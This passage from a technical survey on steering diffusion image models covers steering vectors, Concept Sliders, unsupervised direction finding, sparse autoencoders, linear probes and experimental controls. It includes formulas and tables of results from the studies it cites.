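Building a vector takes 8 minutes for 20 pairs and 16 minutes for 135, most of it spent on fitting the classifiers and averaging. After that, steering requires little computation beyond an addition at each block, though storing one concept takes 243 megabytes.

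### Steering both streams, and models with guidance

In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) add fixed vectors to both the text and image streams to imitate models improved by reinforcement learning. They too found that most of the effect comes from the text stream and the early steps, even though their vectors represent general improvements, such as legible lettering, rather than a single concept.

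Their work also explains a complication in models that run the denoiser twice per step for classifier-free guidance. The formula for guidance at scale $w$ is the same as

$$w\,v_{\text{prompt}}+(1-w)\,v_{\text{uncond}}$$

At a scale of 4.5, guidance multiplies a change in the prompted prediction by 4.5 and a change in the unprompted prediction by −3.5. If a vector changes both predictions equally, the net multiplier is 4.5 − 3.5 = 1, so guidance doesn't amplify the change. If the vector affects only the unprompted run, guidance reverses its effect. Meral and colleagues therefore fit separate vectors for the two runs. Moving a vector from a distilled model to one with ordinary guidance can change its effective strength several-fold, depending on which run it enters.

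Some methods let the user control steering with a single number. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) adds vectors at the normalisation layers of FLUX.1-schnell, with a strength between 0 and 1. As the strength rises, a picture of a woman with an umbrella gradually takes on the neon colours of cyberpunk. *SteeringDiffusion* (2026) proposes a number that trades off a picture's content against its style.

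### Choosing where to steer

The remaining option is to change the text embedding. This requires no extra runs of the denoiser, and the vector doesn't depend on the seed. But *SCALEX* (2025) cautions that such directions mainly reflect what the text encoder has learned about language and give little insight into the image model. Dalva and colleagues add that the vectors for words don't always line up with visual features, so an edit can cause unintended changes.

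The table compares the four places. Its entries come from different models and tasks because none of these studies tested all four under the same conditions.

| Place | Cost | Transfer | Precision | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise estimate | No training; one more denoiser run per concept and step | Poor for stored directions, so the program recomputes them | Good for local edits, with a threshold | The direction needs an unprompted estimate, which distilled models lack |
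| Text embedding | No extra runs, but finding a direction may need optimisation | Independent of the seed | Limited, because one word affects the whole picture | Small edits fail, or associated features change too |
| Bottleneck | About 20 minutes of training with Asyrp, which also doubles the runs during the edit | Good between images of one kind | Good for the main subject, though attributes can mix | Style and background stay the same; large shifts distort the image |
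| Transformer block (*SHIFT*) | 8 to 16 minutes to build, then almost nothing | Good across prompts and steps, and between related models | Good for whole concepts, poor for small objects | Composition and background change |

For a one-off edit on a model with classifier-free guidance, the noise estimate is the easiest thing to steer, because a new concept needs only a new edit prompt. A fixed block vector is better for a service that must suppress the same concept in thousands of images. However, it works only while the operator controls the software, because the model's weights still contain the concept and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the vector.

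## Finding directions from examples or from the model itself

An edit prompt can test only a concept that the user has thought to name. Researchers can instead fit a direction to examples of a concept, or collect the ways a model's pictures or activations vary and then work out what each one means.

### Contrasting prompts, pictures and labels

The best-known method based on contrasting examples is *Concept Sliders*, by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023). For an age slider, the user gives a concept to change, such as "person", and two descriptions, such as "old person" and "young person". Training adjusts a small add-on to the denoiser until its estimate for "person" matches this target, which the original denoiser computes:

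$$\epsilon(x_t,c)+\eta\,\big(\epsilon(x_t,c_+)-\epsilon(x_t,c_-)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the concept, $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the two descriptions, and $\eta$ sets the strength. The bracket is a difference between two noise estimates, as in semantic guidance. But a slider stores its effect in the weights, so generating with one needs no extra denoiser runs.

The add-on is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W+\alpha BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix, a rank-4 adapter has 10,240 numbers, compared with 1.6 million in the matrix itself. Changing $\alpha$ moves the slider, and a negative value reverses the edit. If a concept is hard to put into words, the user can supply pairs of pictures that show it at two strengths. Either way, each new concept needs its own training run.

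With labelled examples, a direction can come from simple averaging. Haas and colleagues generated faces with a model that takes no prompt, and had a classifier score them for 40 attributes. For each attribute they took the faces with the highest and lowest scores, subtracted the bottleneck activations of the second group from those of the first, and averaged:

$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(q_i^+-q_i^-\right)$$

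A few examples were enough for a smile. The same calculation on the starting noise took more than 200.

Averaging also picks up whatever tends to accompany the attribute, as the "glasses" direction of Haas and colleagues showed. They correct for this by projection. To keep a glasses edit from changing age, they remove the part of the glasses direction that points along the age direction. The table shows how the glasses edit changed CLIP's scores before and after they removed unwanted attributes this way.

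| Attribute | Original direction | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Smile | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Hat | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The projection nearly removed the effects on age and gender, but the effect on hats grew almost as large as the effect on glasses. Two directions can be perpendicular in the bottleneck and still change the same part of the picture, because the later layers are nonlinear.

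### Directions without labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a set of vectors and finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Haas and colleagues applied it to the bottleneck activations of randomly generated faces, separately for each denoising step. Several of the leading directions controlled pose, gender, age or smiling. Random vectors of the same length barely changed the faces, and longer ones degraded them. PCA doesn't label the directions it finds, so a person has to look at the edited faces and decide what each one does.

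PCA tends to miss small local changes, such as closing the eyes. To find these, Haas and colleagues use the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of the noise estimate changes when each bottleneck activation changes slightly:

$$J_t=\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,h_t)}{\partial h_t}$$

The leading right singular vectors of the matrix $J_t$ are the perpendicular directions that change the noise estimate most. The full matrix would have about 6.4 billion entries (196,608 × 32,768), so the method finds these directions without computing it. It starts from random vectors, repeatedly multiplies them by $J_t^{\mathsf T}J_t$, and makes them perpendicular again after each multiplication. The vectors gradually turn towards the leading directions.

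This analysis starts from a single face, and a mask can restrict it to one region, such as the eyes. It yielded directions that open and close the eyes or mouth and raise the eyebrows. These directions had similar effects on other faces.

The face model was trained on photographs with the face always in the same position, which probably helps a direction have the same effect in different pictures. The principal components were harder to interpret in the church and bedroom models.

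Two other methods work without labels. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) uses the Jacobian of the U-Net's shrinking half to find directions in the noisy image itself, and reports that different images share many of them. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) trains a fixed number of bottleneck directions together with a second network, the reconstructor. Training favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart, which encourages variety, but a person still has to find out whether each direction has a meaning.

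### Gradients between pictures of one prompt

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, look for the variation within a single concept. The prompt "A picture of a monster" gives a different monster for every seed, and their method finds changes to the vector for "monster" that would favour some of these monsters over others. It works as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 pictures from the prompt.
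2. Choose two of them, $i$ and $j$. Add noise to picture $i$ and have the denoiser predict the clean image.
3. Measure the squared distance between this prediction and picture $j$.
4. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the word's vector. The opposite of the gradient is the small change to the word that brings the prediction closer to picture $j$ fastest.
5. Repeat until there are 10,000 gradients, then break them down into a smaller set of directions with PCA or a sparse autoencoder.

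To steer, the program adds a multiple of one of these directions to the word's vector. The gradient has the form

$$g=2J^{\mathsf T}\left(\hat z_0-z_0^{(j)}\right)$$

where $\hat z_0$ is the predicted latent image, $z_0^{(j)}$ is the latent image of picture $j$, and $J$ records how the prediction responds to the word's vector. Multiplying by $J^{\mathsf T}$ discards any difference between the pictures that the word can't influence.

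For large models, Skierś and colleagues compute gradients only at the highest noise level, where almost nothing of picture $i$ remains. The model's prediction at that level should be close to the average picture for the prompt, so each gradient mainly reflects how picture $j$ differs from that average.

They first tested the method on a small model trained on coloured shapes, for which they knew the true directions. The method found the correct number of dimensions for squares (three) and triangles (four), but it found eight for circles, which varied in only six ways. The directions it found covered at least 94% of the true ones. Nothing in the training data corresponded to the two extra dimensions for circles, yet moving along them changed the picture 6 to 9 times as much as moving along random directions. A model can therefore respond strongly to a direction that represents no concept in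 its training data.

The main tests used SDXL and SDXL-DMD, a faster model distilled from it. For five concepts, a direction from the method changed the picture about three times as much as a random direction of the same length, as measured by DreamSim, an automatic measure of visual difference. A vision-language model classified the concept as the main change in 97.7% of the picture pairs made with sparse-autoencoder directions. The figure was 94.0% for SliderSpace, which applies PCA to CLIP's vectors for generated pictures and trains a slider for each principal component.

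Skierś and colleagues also used the directions to restore variety to the distilled model, whose pictures of a given concept tend to look alike. They added random combinations of three directions and used FID to compare the results with pictures from the original SDXL. The FID fell from 86.9 to 38.9 for "person", but only from 104.0 to 99.6 for "monster". Combinations of PCA directions slightly worsened the score for "monster", to 107.5.

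In the standard setup, the method produced more varied pictures than SliderSpace. With equal computing time, it still did so for four of the five concepts, though only barely for "dog". SliderSpace produced more varied pictures for "car".

PCA found between 65 and 95 directions per concept, and the sparse autoencoder found between 1,425 and 1,880, none of which come with names. Skierś and colleagues show some directions that have no visible effect and others that only add strange textures. Steering one word strongly can also change other subjects in the picture, because each word's vector depends on the rest of the prompt.

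The directions lie in the text embedding, and *SCALEX* cautions that such directions may reflect language more than the image model. But because the gradients pass through the denoiser, the directions at least show which changes to a word the denoiser responds to.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number inside a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, in the hope that each direction has one meaning. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero. The decoder uses these coefficients to rebuild the vector:

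$$z=\phi\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, called a feature, and its coefficient $z_i$ measures how active the feature is. The function $\phi$ sets most coefficients to zero. The full list of features is called the dictionary.

Training has to rebuild the activations accurately from few features. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three common ways of doing this. All three start from the reconstruction error $\frac1D\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$, where $D$ is the number of entries in $x$.

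| Type | How it limits the active features | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Penalises the total size of the coefficients | $\lambda\sum_i \lvert z_i\rvert$ |
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero | A term that trains inactive features on the remaining error |
| JumpReLU | Sets a coefficient to zero unless it passes a learned threshold | $\lambda$ times the number of active features |

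The L1 penalty affects which concepts get their own direction. Suppose activations had two dimensions and the dictionary had three features: (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "dress" and (0.6, 0.8) for "red dress". The vector (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 × "red" plus 1.6 × "dress", with a penalty of $2.8\lambda$. It also equals 2 × "red dress", with a penalty of $2\lambda$. Training would lead to the second description because its penalty is lower, leaving "red" and "dress" inactive. Searching pictures of red dresses for a "red" feature would then find nothing, although the dictionary contains one.

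Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary. In one case, Xu and colleagues' autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance in the activations with only 1.5% of its features in use. In every matched comparison, the usual remedy of starting the shared bias $b$ at the average activation increased the share of features in use.

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, found the same problem in FLUX.1-schnell. Most of the variation in its activations lies in a few dozen dimensions, and without correction more than 99% of the features never became active. Rescaling the activations to give every principal component equal variance cut the inactive share to below 30%.

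### Naming a feature and adding it back

Training gives features numbers instead of names. To name one, researchers run the model on many prompts, collect the pictures in which the feature is most active, mark where in each picture it is active, and look for something these places have in common. A person can do this for a few dozen features, but a dictionary may have tens of thousands.

Shabalin and colleagues automated the process with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose AI model. They gave it the pictures that most strongly activated a feature, with the active areas painted blue, and had it describe what the pictures had in common. They then used the same model to classify further pictures, one at a time, by whether they fitted the description. A feature scores well if these classifications match its activity. Sparse-autoencoder features generally scored higher than individual neurons,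 though a few neurons scored very high.

A high score doesn't guarantee a useful concept. Shabalin and colleagues also built dictionaries directly from stored activations, and these scored about as well as the sparse autoencoders. On inspection, most of the dictionaries' entries represented colours, textures or regions, whereas the autoencoders' features were more often objects such as hats and faces. The scores may also reflect Gemini's biases, because it both wrote and graded the descriptions.

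To steer with a feature, the program adds a multiple of $d_i$ to the activations, either at every position or only at chosen ones, such as an area the user paints where the feature should appear. The autoencoder doesn't need to run during generation unless the method needs the current coefficients.

Classifier-free guidance requires one more decision, because it doesn't amplify a change that is the same in both runs of the denoiser. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, therefore add the feature in the prompted run and subtract it in the other. If each change shifts that run's output by $\delta$ in opposite directions, guidance at scale $s$ gives

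$$s\,\delta+(1-s)(-\delta)=(2s-1)\,\delta$$

At a scale of 7.5, this is 14 times the original shift.

### Results on SDXL Turbo and FLUX

Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a U-Net model that can make a picture in one step. They chose the 4 of its 11 transformer blocks with the greatest effect on the image, and recorded what each block adds to its input for 1.5 million prompts. Each block works on a 16 × 16 grid, so this gave 384 million vectors per block. Their best autoencoders had 5,120 features, of which 160 could be active at each position.

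The training data came from one-step generation, but the features also worked in SDXL Turbo with four steps and in the ordinary SDXL model, which takes many more.

To measure how well the features steer, Surkov and colleagues transferred parts of one picture into another. They used 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny". For each pair, they did the following:

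1. Generate both pictures from the same seed and find the pig and the bunny with a segmentation model.
2. Measure each feature's share of the total activity inside each outline.
3. Rank the features by the difference between the two shares.
4. Generate the bunny again, adding features typical of the pig and subtracting features typical of the bunny.

They used CLIP to measure how well each edited picture matched the new description, and LPIPS to measure how much the picture had changed. For a given amount of change, editing with the features gave a better match than editing with neurons or whole activations in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting objects; in one example, the object moved elsewhere instead of disappearing.

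Surkov and colleagues call a simpler alternative "highly effective": transferring the whole activation inside the outline, without an autoencoder. As they transferred more sparse features at normal strength, the results approached those of whole-activation transfer. Sparse features therefore have the advantage of letting a user transfer part of an object's appearance, but not of producing a stronger edit.

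The blocks also had different roles. Edits to colour, material, background and style mostly drew on features from one late block, and edits to objects on the block before it. Features at the bottleneck had little effect. This may seem to conflict with Kwon and colleagues' results, but Kwon and colleagues shifted the bottleneck activations directly in models that take no prompt, while these features describe only what one transformer block adds. (Tınaz and colleagues have used sparse autoencoders to study when in the run a picture's composition is settled.)

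Shabalin and colleagues applied the method to FLUX.1-schnell, a transformer with 12 billion parameters. Their main dictionary had about 64,000 features for a block roughly halfway through the model. They steered in the first five of seven steps, because steering in all seven left visible artefacts.

Features often had the effect their top pictures suggested, but only with a suitable prompt. A feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details and needed more complex prompts. These findings come from examples, without success rates. They suggest that a feature in the middle of the network can adjust a picture when earlier layers have already produced something related to it, but can't always introduce something unrelated.

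### Starting from a concept and finding its feature

A user who wants to steer usually starts with a concept and needs to find a feature for it. Surkov and colleagues' ranking requires a generated picture that already shows the desired result. Two methods from 2026 don't need such a picture because they use networks that connect pictures with text.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, first train a sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty on the bottleneck of a U-Net. They then freeze it and learn a linear map from the coefficients to a shift of the activations:

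$$\Delta h=W_\Delta z+b_\Delta$$

Training uses 1,000 real images and a CLIP loss like Asyrp's. He and colleagues take the features with the largest weights in $W_\Delta$ to represent the concept, and they usually steer with only the top one.

The evaluation covered five facial attributes, each tested on 32 images. The Editing Precision Ratio is the average change in a classifier's score for the target attribute divided by the average change in its scores for the other attributes. The table gives this ratio for several methods. The "No edit" column covers images that were only inverted and reconstructed.

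| Attribute | No edit | Concept Sliders | Asyrp | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 0.95 | 3.20 | 4.47 |
| Big nose | 0.21 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Young | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Beards | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.74 | 2.16 |
| Blond hair | 0.11 | 0.76 | 1.17 | 1.39 |

CASL has the highest ratio for every attribute, but the results vary a lot between images. For smiling, the spread is 2.3 around an average of 4.47. With 32 images, only the lead for smiling is hard to explain by chance. The ratio also uses absolute changes, so an edit that removed a smile would count as much as one that added it. Concept Sliders usually changed the other attributes more than the target, but they need a model that takes prompts, so they probably ran on a different model from CASL's.

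We can learn less from CASL's edits about the autoencoder's own directions than the method's name suggests. When CASL edits with one feature, it adds a column of $W_\Delta$, which was fitted using CLIP during training, rather than the feature's decoder direction $d_i$. The feature determines where and how strongly CASL adds this vector. For smiling, the top feature alone could distinguish smiling from unsmiling faces with only 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, yet the edit based on it was the most precise of the five.

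Xu and colleagues keep the decoder directions and use SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, to search them. For each feature, they cut out the 64 image patches in which it is most active, each from a different picture. SigLIP 2 turns the patches into vectors, and their average, weighted by activity, becomes the feature's entry in an index. A text query such as "red dress" retrieves the feature whose entry is closest to the query's vector.

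A direct search for "red dress" often finds features for dresses in general, since the query names the object as well as the colour. Xu and colleagues therefore also try a contrastive search, which subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" before looking for a match. The user can check the matched feature by looking at the patches behind it.

In every one of these methods, some person or model decides what a direction means:

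| Method | What the user supplies | What decides the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | Two descriptions, or pairs of pictures | The text encoder, or the user's choice of pictures |
| Averaged differences | An attribute and a classifier for it | The classifier and the labels it learned from |
| PCA and Jacobian directions | Nothing, or a mask | A person who looks at the edits |
| ELROND | One word | A person who looks at the edits |
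| Shabalin and colleagues | Prompts for collecting activations | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| CASL | Two descriptions and 1,000 images | CLIP |
| D-Scope | A text query | SigLIP 2, with patches that a person can check |

Methods that find directions without labels come closest to describing the model using its own concepts, but the names people give these directions are interpretations. Methods that use CLIP or SigLIP 2 can scale to thousands of features, but they may carry over those networks' mistakes.

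### When a readable feature doesn't steer

A sparse autoencoder's encoder determines when a feature is active, and its decoder, which has separate weights, supplies the direction that a researcher adds. Researchers name a feature based on pictures in which it is active, so the name describes only what activates the feature, not what adding its direction does. The added direction may have no effect on later layers, or may affect them only in certain pictures.

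Xu and colleagues tested single decoder directions on 1,000 cases: 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. They used two transformers that generate an image in one step (SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt) and SANA, the slower model that SANA-Sprint learned from. For each case, they kept the seed and prompt fixed and added one direction inside the outline of the object. For comparison, they generated a picture with the target description and added the full difference in activations between the two runs.

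The table gives the average increase in SigLIP 2's match between the object and the description, multiplied by 1,000. The results for single features are averages over 15 dictionaries.

| Model | Full difference | One feature, contrastive search | One feature, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 30.6 | 21.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 19.9 | 17.9 |
| SANA | 34.8 | 28.4 | 19.8 |

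On average, a single feature achieved about 70% to 80% of the gain from the full difference. But the feature whose patches best matched the full description was usually not the best one to add. The contrastive search did better with all 15 dictionaries on all three models, even though both searches chose from the same features.

These gains are probably overestimated. Xu and colleagues tried several strengths for each case and kept the one with the highest SigLIP 2 score, having already used SigLIP 2 to choose the feature. Picking the best of several attempts can produce a gain even with random directions, as it did in Xu, Ying and colleagues' work on faulty images. A similar test with random directions would show how much of the gain here comes from the choice of feature.

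Using only one feature didn't make the edits more local either. On SANA-Sprint, LPIPS outside the object was 0.15 to 0.18 with the contrastive search and 0.15 with the full difference. In one example, doubling the strength didn't improve the object but nearly doubled the change around it.

The most systematic study of how readability relates to steering used language models, so it is only indirect evidence about image models. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models. An AI judge scored how well short descriptions of the features predicted when they were active, and how well adding the features steered the text. The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the autoencoder with the more readable features also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared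 with 50% by chance.

The link was strongest in autoencoders that used few features at a time, and absent in those that used many. Since the study compared the average scores of whole autoencoders, it can't show how often an individual readable feature fails to steer.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's predictions for the next word. This raised one model's steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 2. The improvement was almost uncorrelated with how readable the features were (−0.069). Because this correlation covers only the gain from selection, the best steering features could still be readable.

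Conversely, a concept can still appear in the picture after a probe can no longer detect it at one layer. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, trained linear probes to recognise 20 kinds of object in the activations of one SDXL-Turbo block. Baker then suppressed the matching features just enough that the probe recognised the object at no more than 5% of the image positions where it had previously found it, or by the maximum the search allowed if that target wasn't met. A classifier still recognised the object in the finished pictures about 32% of the time. Later blocks can restore the object because they also receive the prompt.

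Choosing the strength by generating pictures and checking them worked better. With the same features, the share of pictures that still showed the object fell to 17%. For features chosen by an earlier method, SAeUron, it fell from 28% to 6%. But for Baker's features, this search took about 300,000 times as much computation per concept as the search with the probe.

Baker also used the same features to insert objects. SAeUron's features were best for removal at both settings, but when Baker reused the strengths found by generating pictures, features chosen with the new method inserted objects more precisely, with an Editing Precision Ratio of 2.64 compared with 2.48 for SAeUron's. CASL did poorly at both tasks, with insertion ratios of 0.51 to 0.64, which Baker attributes partly to the different model and the wider range of concepts. A feature that removes a concept well may therefore be a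 poor choice for adding it, so each use needs its own test on finished pictures.

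## Testing whether a concept is represented inside the model

A successful edit shows that steering the model changed the image. Saying that the model "represents the concept" is a stronger statement, and people use it to mean at least four different things. The table lists these claims from weakest to strongest, with the evidence that a semantic-guidance edit for "glasses" provides about each.

| Claim | How to test it | Evidence from a semantic-guidance edit |
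|---|---|---|
| The output varies with the word | Change the word and keep the seed | Strong: adding "glasses" to the calculation puts glasses in the picture |
| A simple classifier can read the property from the activations | Fit the classifier on some pictures and try it on others | None: the method doesn't look inside the denoiser |
| Changing those activations changes the property and little else | Alter the activations and compare the two pictures | None: the push comes after the denoiser's last layer |
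| The same direction works across subjects and seeds | Compute the direction once and reuse it | Negative: the stored direction failed when the seed or composition changed |

A program that stored one finished picture for every possible prompt would satisfy the weakest claim, even though nothing inside it represented glasses. The edits in *SEGA* rule out such a program, because the position of the glasses depends on the partly formed image as well as on the word. But the denoiser receives the word at every step, so an edit can't show whether anything inside it represents glasses when no prompt mentions them. To find out, a researcher has to look at the denoiser's activations.

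### Reading a property with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple model that predicts a property from a network's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. If $h$ is the activation vector at one position in the picture, the probe computes

$$\text{score}=w\cdot h+b$$

and might label the position "foreground" if the score is above zero. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on some pictures and measures the accuracy on others. The probe is simple on purpose. A large network could work out the property for itself from almost any description of the picture, but a weighted sum can only pick up what the activations already make explicit. The vector $w$ is also a direction, the one along which the score rises fastest, so it is a natural candidate for steering.

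Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used probes to test whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents depth, although its training included no depth data. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each, using a different prompt and starting noise for every picture, and kept 617 after removing corrupted, offensive and flat-looking ones. They labeled the pictures with two existing programs, TRACER, which outlines the most prominent object, and MiDaS, which estimates the relative distance of every pixel. At each step, they fitted a separate probe for each of 16 self-attention layers, which exchange information between positions in the image. They used 246 pictures for fitting and 371 for testing.

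For the foreground, they scored the probe with the Dice coefficient, which compares the predicted area $A$ with the labelled area $B$:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The overlap score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The depth score is the root mean square error, where lower is better. The researchers repeated the test on a denoiser with random weights and on the network that converts between latent images and pixels.

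| Where the activations came from | Step | Foreground overlap | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Image conversion network | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Trained denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Image conversion network | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Random denoiser, best result | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The results at step 5 are the most informative, because the conversion network cannot yet detect the object through the noise, while the probe on the denoiser's activations has already reached nearly its final accuracy. By step 15 the noisy image is almost the finished picture, and even the conversion network has a foreground score of 0.71. The probe's scores rose steeply over the first five steps and then levelled off. In one example, a picture of a hotel room, the probe recovered the layout at step 5, but MiDaS could not recover it from the decoded image until step 11.

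These scores measure agreement with TRACER and MiDaS, which make mistakes. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) notes the same limit for models that plan a car's path.

A probe's score can go up while the model gets worse at its task. In *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a diffusion transformer's activations match corresponding parts of objects in different pictures. When they set the updates from the feed-forward layers in the early blocks to zero, the matching score improved, but the model's prediction error rose from 0.385 to 0.418. They think these layers store information about the noise and the clean image that the model needs later but that interferes with the matching.

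### Moving an object by changing the activations

To test whether Stable Diffusion uses the information their probes had found, Chen and colleagues changed it. For each test picture they drew five new positions for the main object, 90 to 120 pixels away both horizontally and vertically in a picture 512 pixels wide. For each new position, they did the following:

1. Run the model again with the same prompt and starting noise.
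2. In the first five steps, stop at self-attention layers in the expanding half of the U-Net.
3. Adjust the activations along the probe's gradient until the probe reports the object at the new position.
4. Put the adjusted activations back and continue the run.
5. Outline the main object in the finished picture with TRACER and compare the outline with the requested position.

The median overlap with the requested position was 0.69. The original pictures already had a median overlap of 0.46, because a large object still overlaps its own shifted outline, so the intervention closed a little under half of the gap to a perfect match. For depth, the researchers shifted the whole depth map and changed all the self-attention layers in the first three steps, and the median error fell from 1.02 to 0.63.

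Chen and colleagues compared these results with making no change, rather than with making a random change of the same size. But they chose the object's new positions at random, which provides much of the same evidence. A change that merely disturbed the picture might well move the object, but would move it to the requested position only by chance.

The experiment also supports the claim that one direction works across subjects and seeds. The foreground probe is linear, so its gradient at every position is a multiple of the same vector, its weights for "foreground" minus its weights for "background". The optimiser rescales each entry, so the actual change follows this vector only roughly. The intervention therefore approximately adds one direction where the object should be and subtracts it elsewhere, whether the object is a person, a car or a chair.

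The claim that little else changes has less support. The scores measure only the object's position or the depth map. The evidence about the rest of the picture consists of examples, such as several pictures generated from one seed in which a motorbike moves across the scene.

### Composition first, then style

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) also combined reading with intervention, but used sparse autoencoders instead of probes. They trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 50 steps. They labelled each feature with the objects whose outlines it tended to match in finished pictures. They could then use the features active at each position to predict where each noun in a new prompt would appear.

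The score for each prediction was the area shared by the predicted and actual outlines, divided by the total area they cover together. At the first step, before the sampler had changed the noise, predictions from the bottleneck activations averaged about 0.26, even though the image implied by the denoiser's output at that step contained no visible trace of the scene. Accuracy had levelled off by the middle of the run.

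A score of 0.26 is hard to judge on its own. Main subjects are often near the centre, so always marking the centre would also overlap with many of them, and Tinaz and colleagues give no score for doing this. Their interventions are better evidence. In one experiment, they tried to confine an object, such as a bee or a book, to one quarter of the picture by adding its features at the bottleneck inside that quarter and subtracting them elsewhere. In another, they added a feature for a cartoon look, a painting or a beach scene at every position.

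| Stage of the run | Object in the requested quarter | Picture closer to the target style | Visual change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

Random placement would put the object in the correct quarter 25% of the time, so the placement edits worked well only in the early stage. Style edits in the early stage rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. In the middle stage, they changed the style and kept the layout, and in the late stage they changed only fine texture.

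The style percentages overstate how well the edits worked. Tinaz and colleagues counted any rise in CLIP similarity to the target as a success, however small, and an irrelevant change might produce a rise about half the time. Late edits that changed only texture could therefore score 78%. The average rise was about three times as large in the middle stage as in either of the other two.

The early placement pushes were also ten times as strong as the middle-stage ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing. However, the middle-stage pushes already distorted the pictures, which suggests that stronger pushes would not have helped. In one example, an attempt to put a book in the top left corner turned a teacup there into a book and left the original book where it was.

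Chen and colleagues likewise found that late interventions couldn't move the main object, even though the probes were most accurate late in the run. A test that intervenes only late could therefore miss a representation that the model used earlier. Anyone testing for a concept should intervene at several stages before concluding that it is absent.

### Controls for a steering experiment

A picture can change in the expected way for reasons unrelated to the concept. Each of these controls tests for one such reason.

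| Control | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| A random direction of equal size | Any push this large would have had the same effect |
| The direction for an unrelated word | Every meaningful edit has this side effect, such as a more detailed picture |
| An untrained network of the same design | The probe's score comes from its input or from the fitting |
| Many seeds, chosen in advance | The effect depends on a lucky starting noise |
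| Raters who don't know which picture was steered | The raters notice the concept because they expect it |
| The same test with the text fixed or absent | The text encoder supplied the concept |

Haas and colleagues used random directions of equal size as a control, but this is a weak control. In a bottleneck of 32,768 numbers, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{32768}\approx 0.006$. If real activations vary mainly along a few directions, as they do in FLUX, a random vector is nearly orthogonal to all of them, and the later layers may hardly respond to it.

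Steering along the direction for an unrelated concept is a harder test, because the model does respond to it. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, though they studied models that produce words and pieces of images one after another with the same weights, rather than diffusion models. A vector for low image resolution made a model write shorter texts. Vectors for other concepts shortened the texts much less, if at all, so the effect didn't come from steering in general. The equivalent test for semantic guidance is to run the same seeds with an unrelated edit prompt, at the same edit scale and threshold, and count how often the target concept appears.

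Zeng and colleagues also did not tell their judge, an AI model, which picture was steered. The judge saw the steered and unsteered pictures in random order and chose the one that showed more of a given quality. For the emotion vector, the program chose at random whether to ask about "happy" or "sad", so a judge that always preferred the more striking picture would be right only about half the time. The judge agreed with human raters at a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

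The final measurement should also be independent of the probe. *Beyond Surface Statistics* comes close to this. It trained its probes on labels from TRACER and MiDaS, but then applied those programs directly to the finished pictures. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) corrupts one transformer block at a time in video models and records how much a probe's rating of physical plausibility changes. This result is harder to interpret, because the corruption may have disrupted the probe's rating without making the video less plausible.

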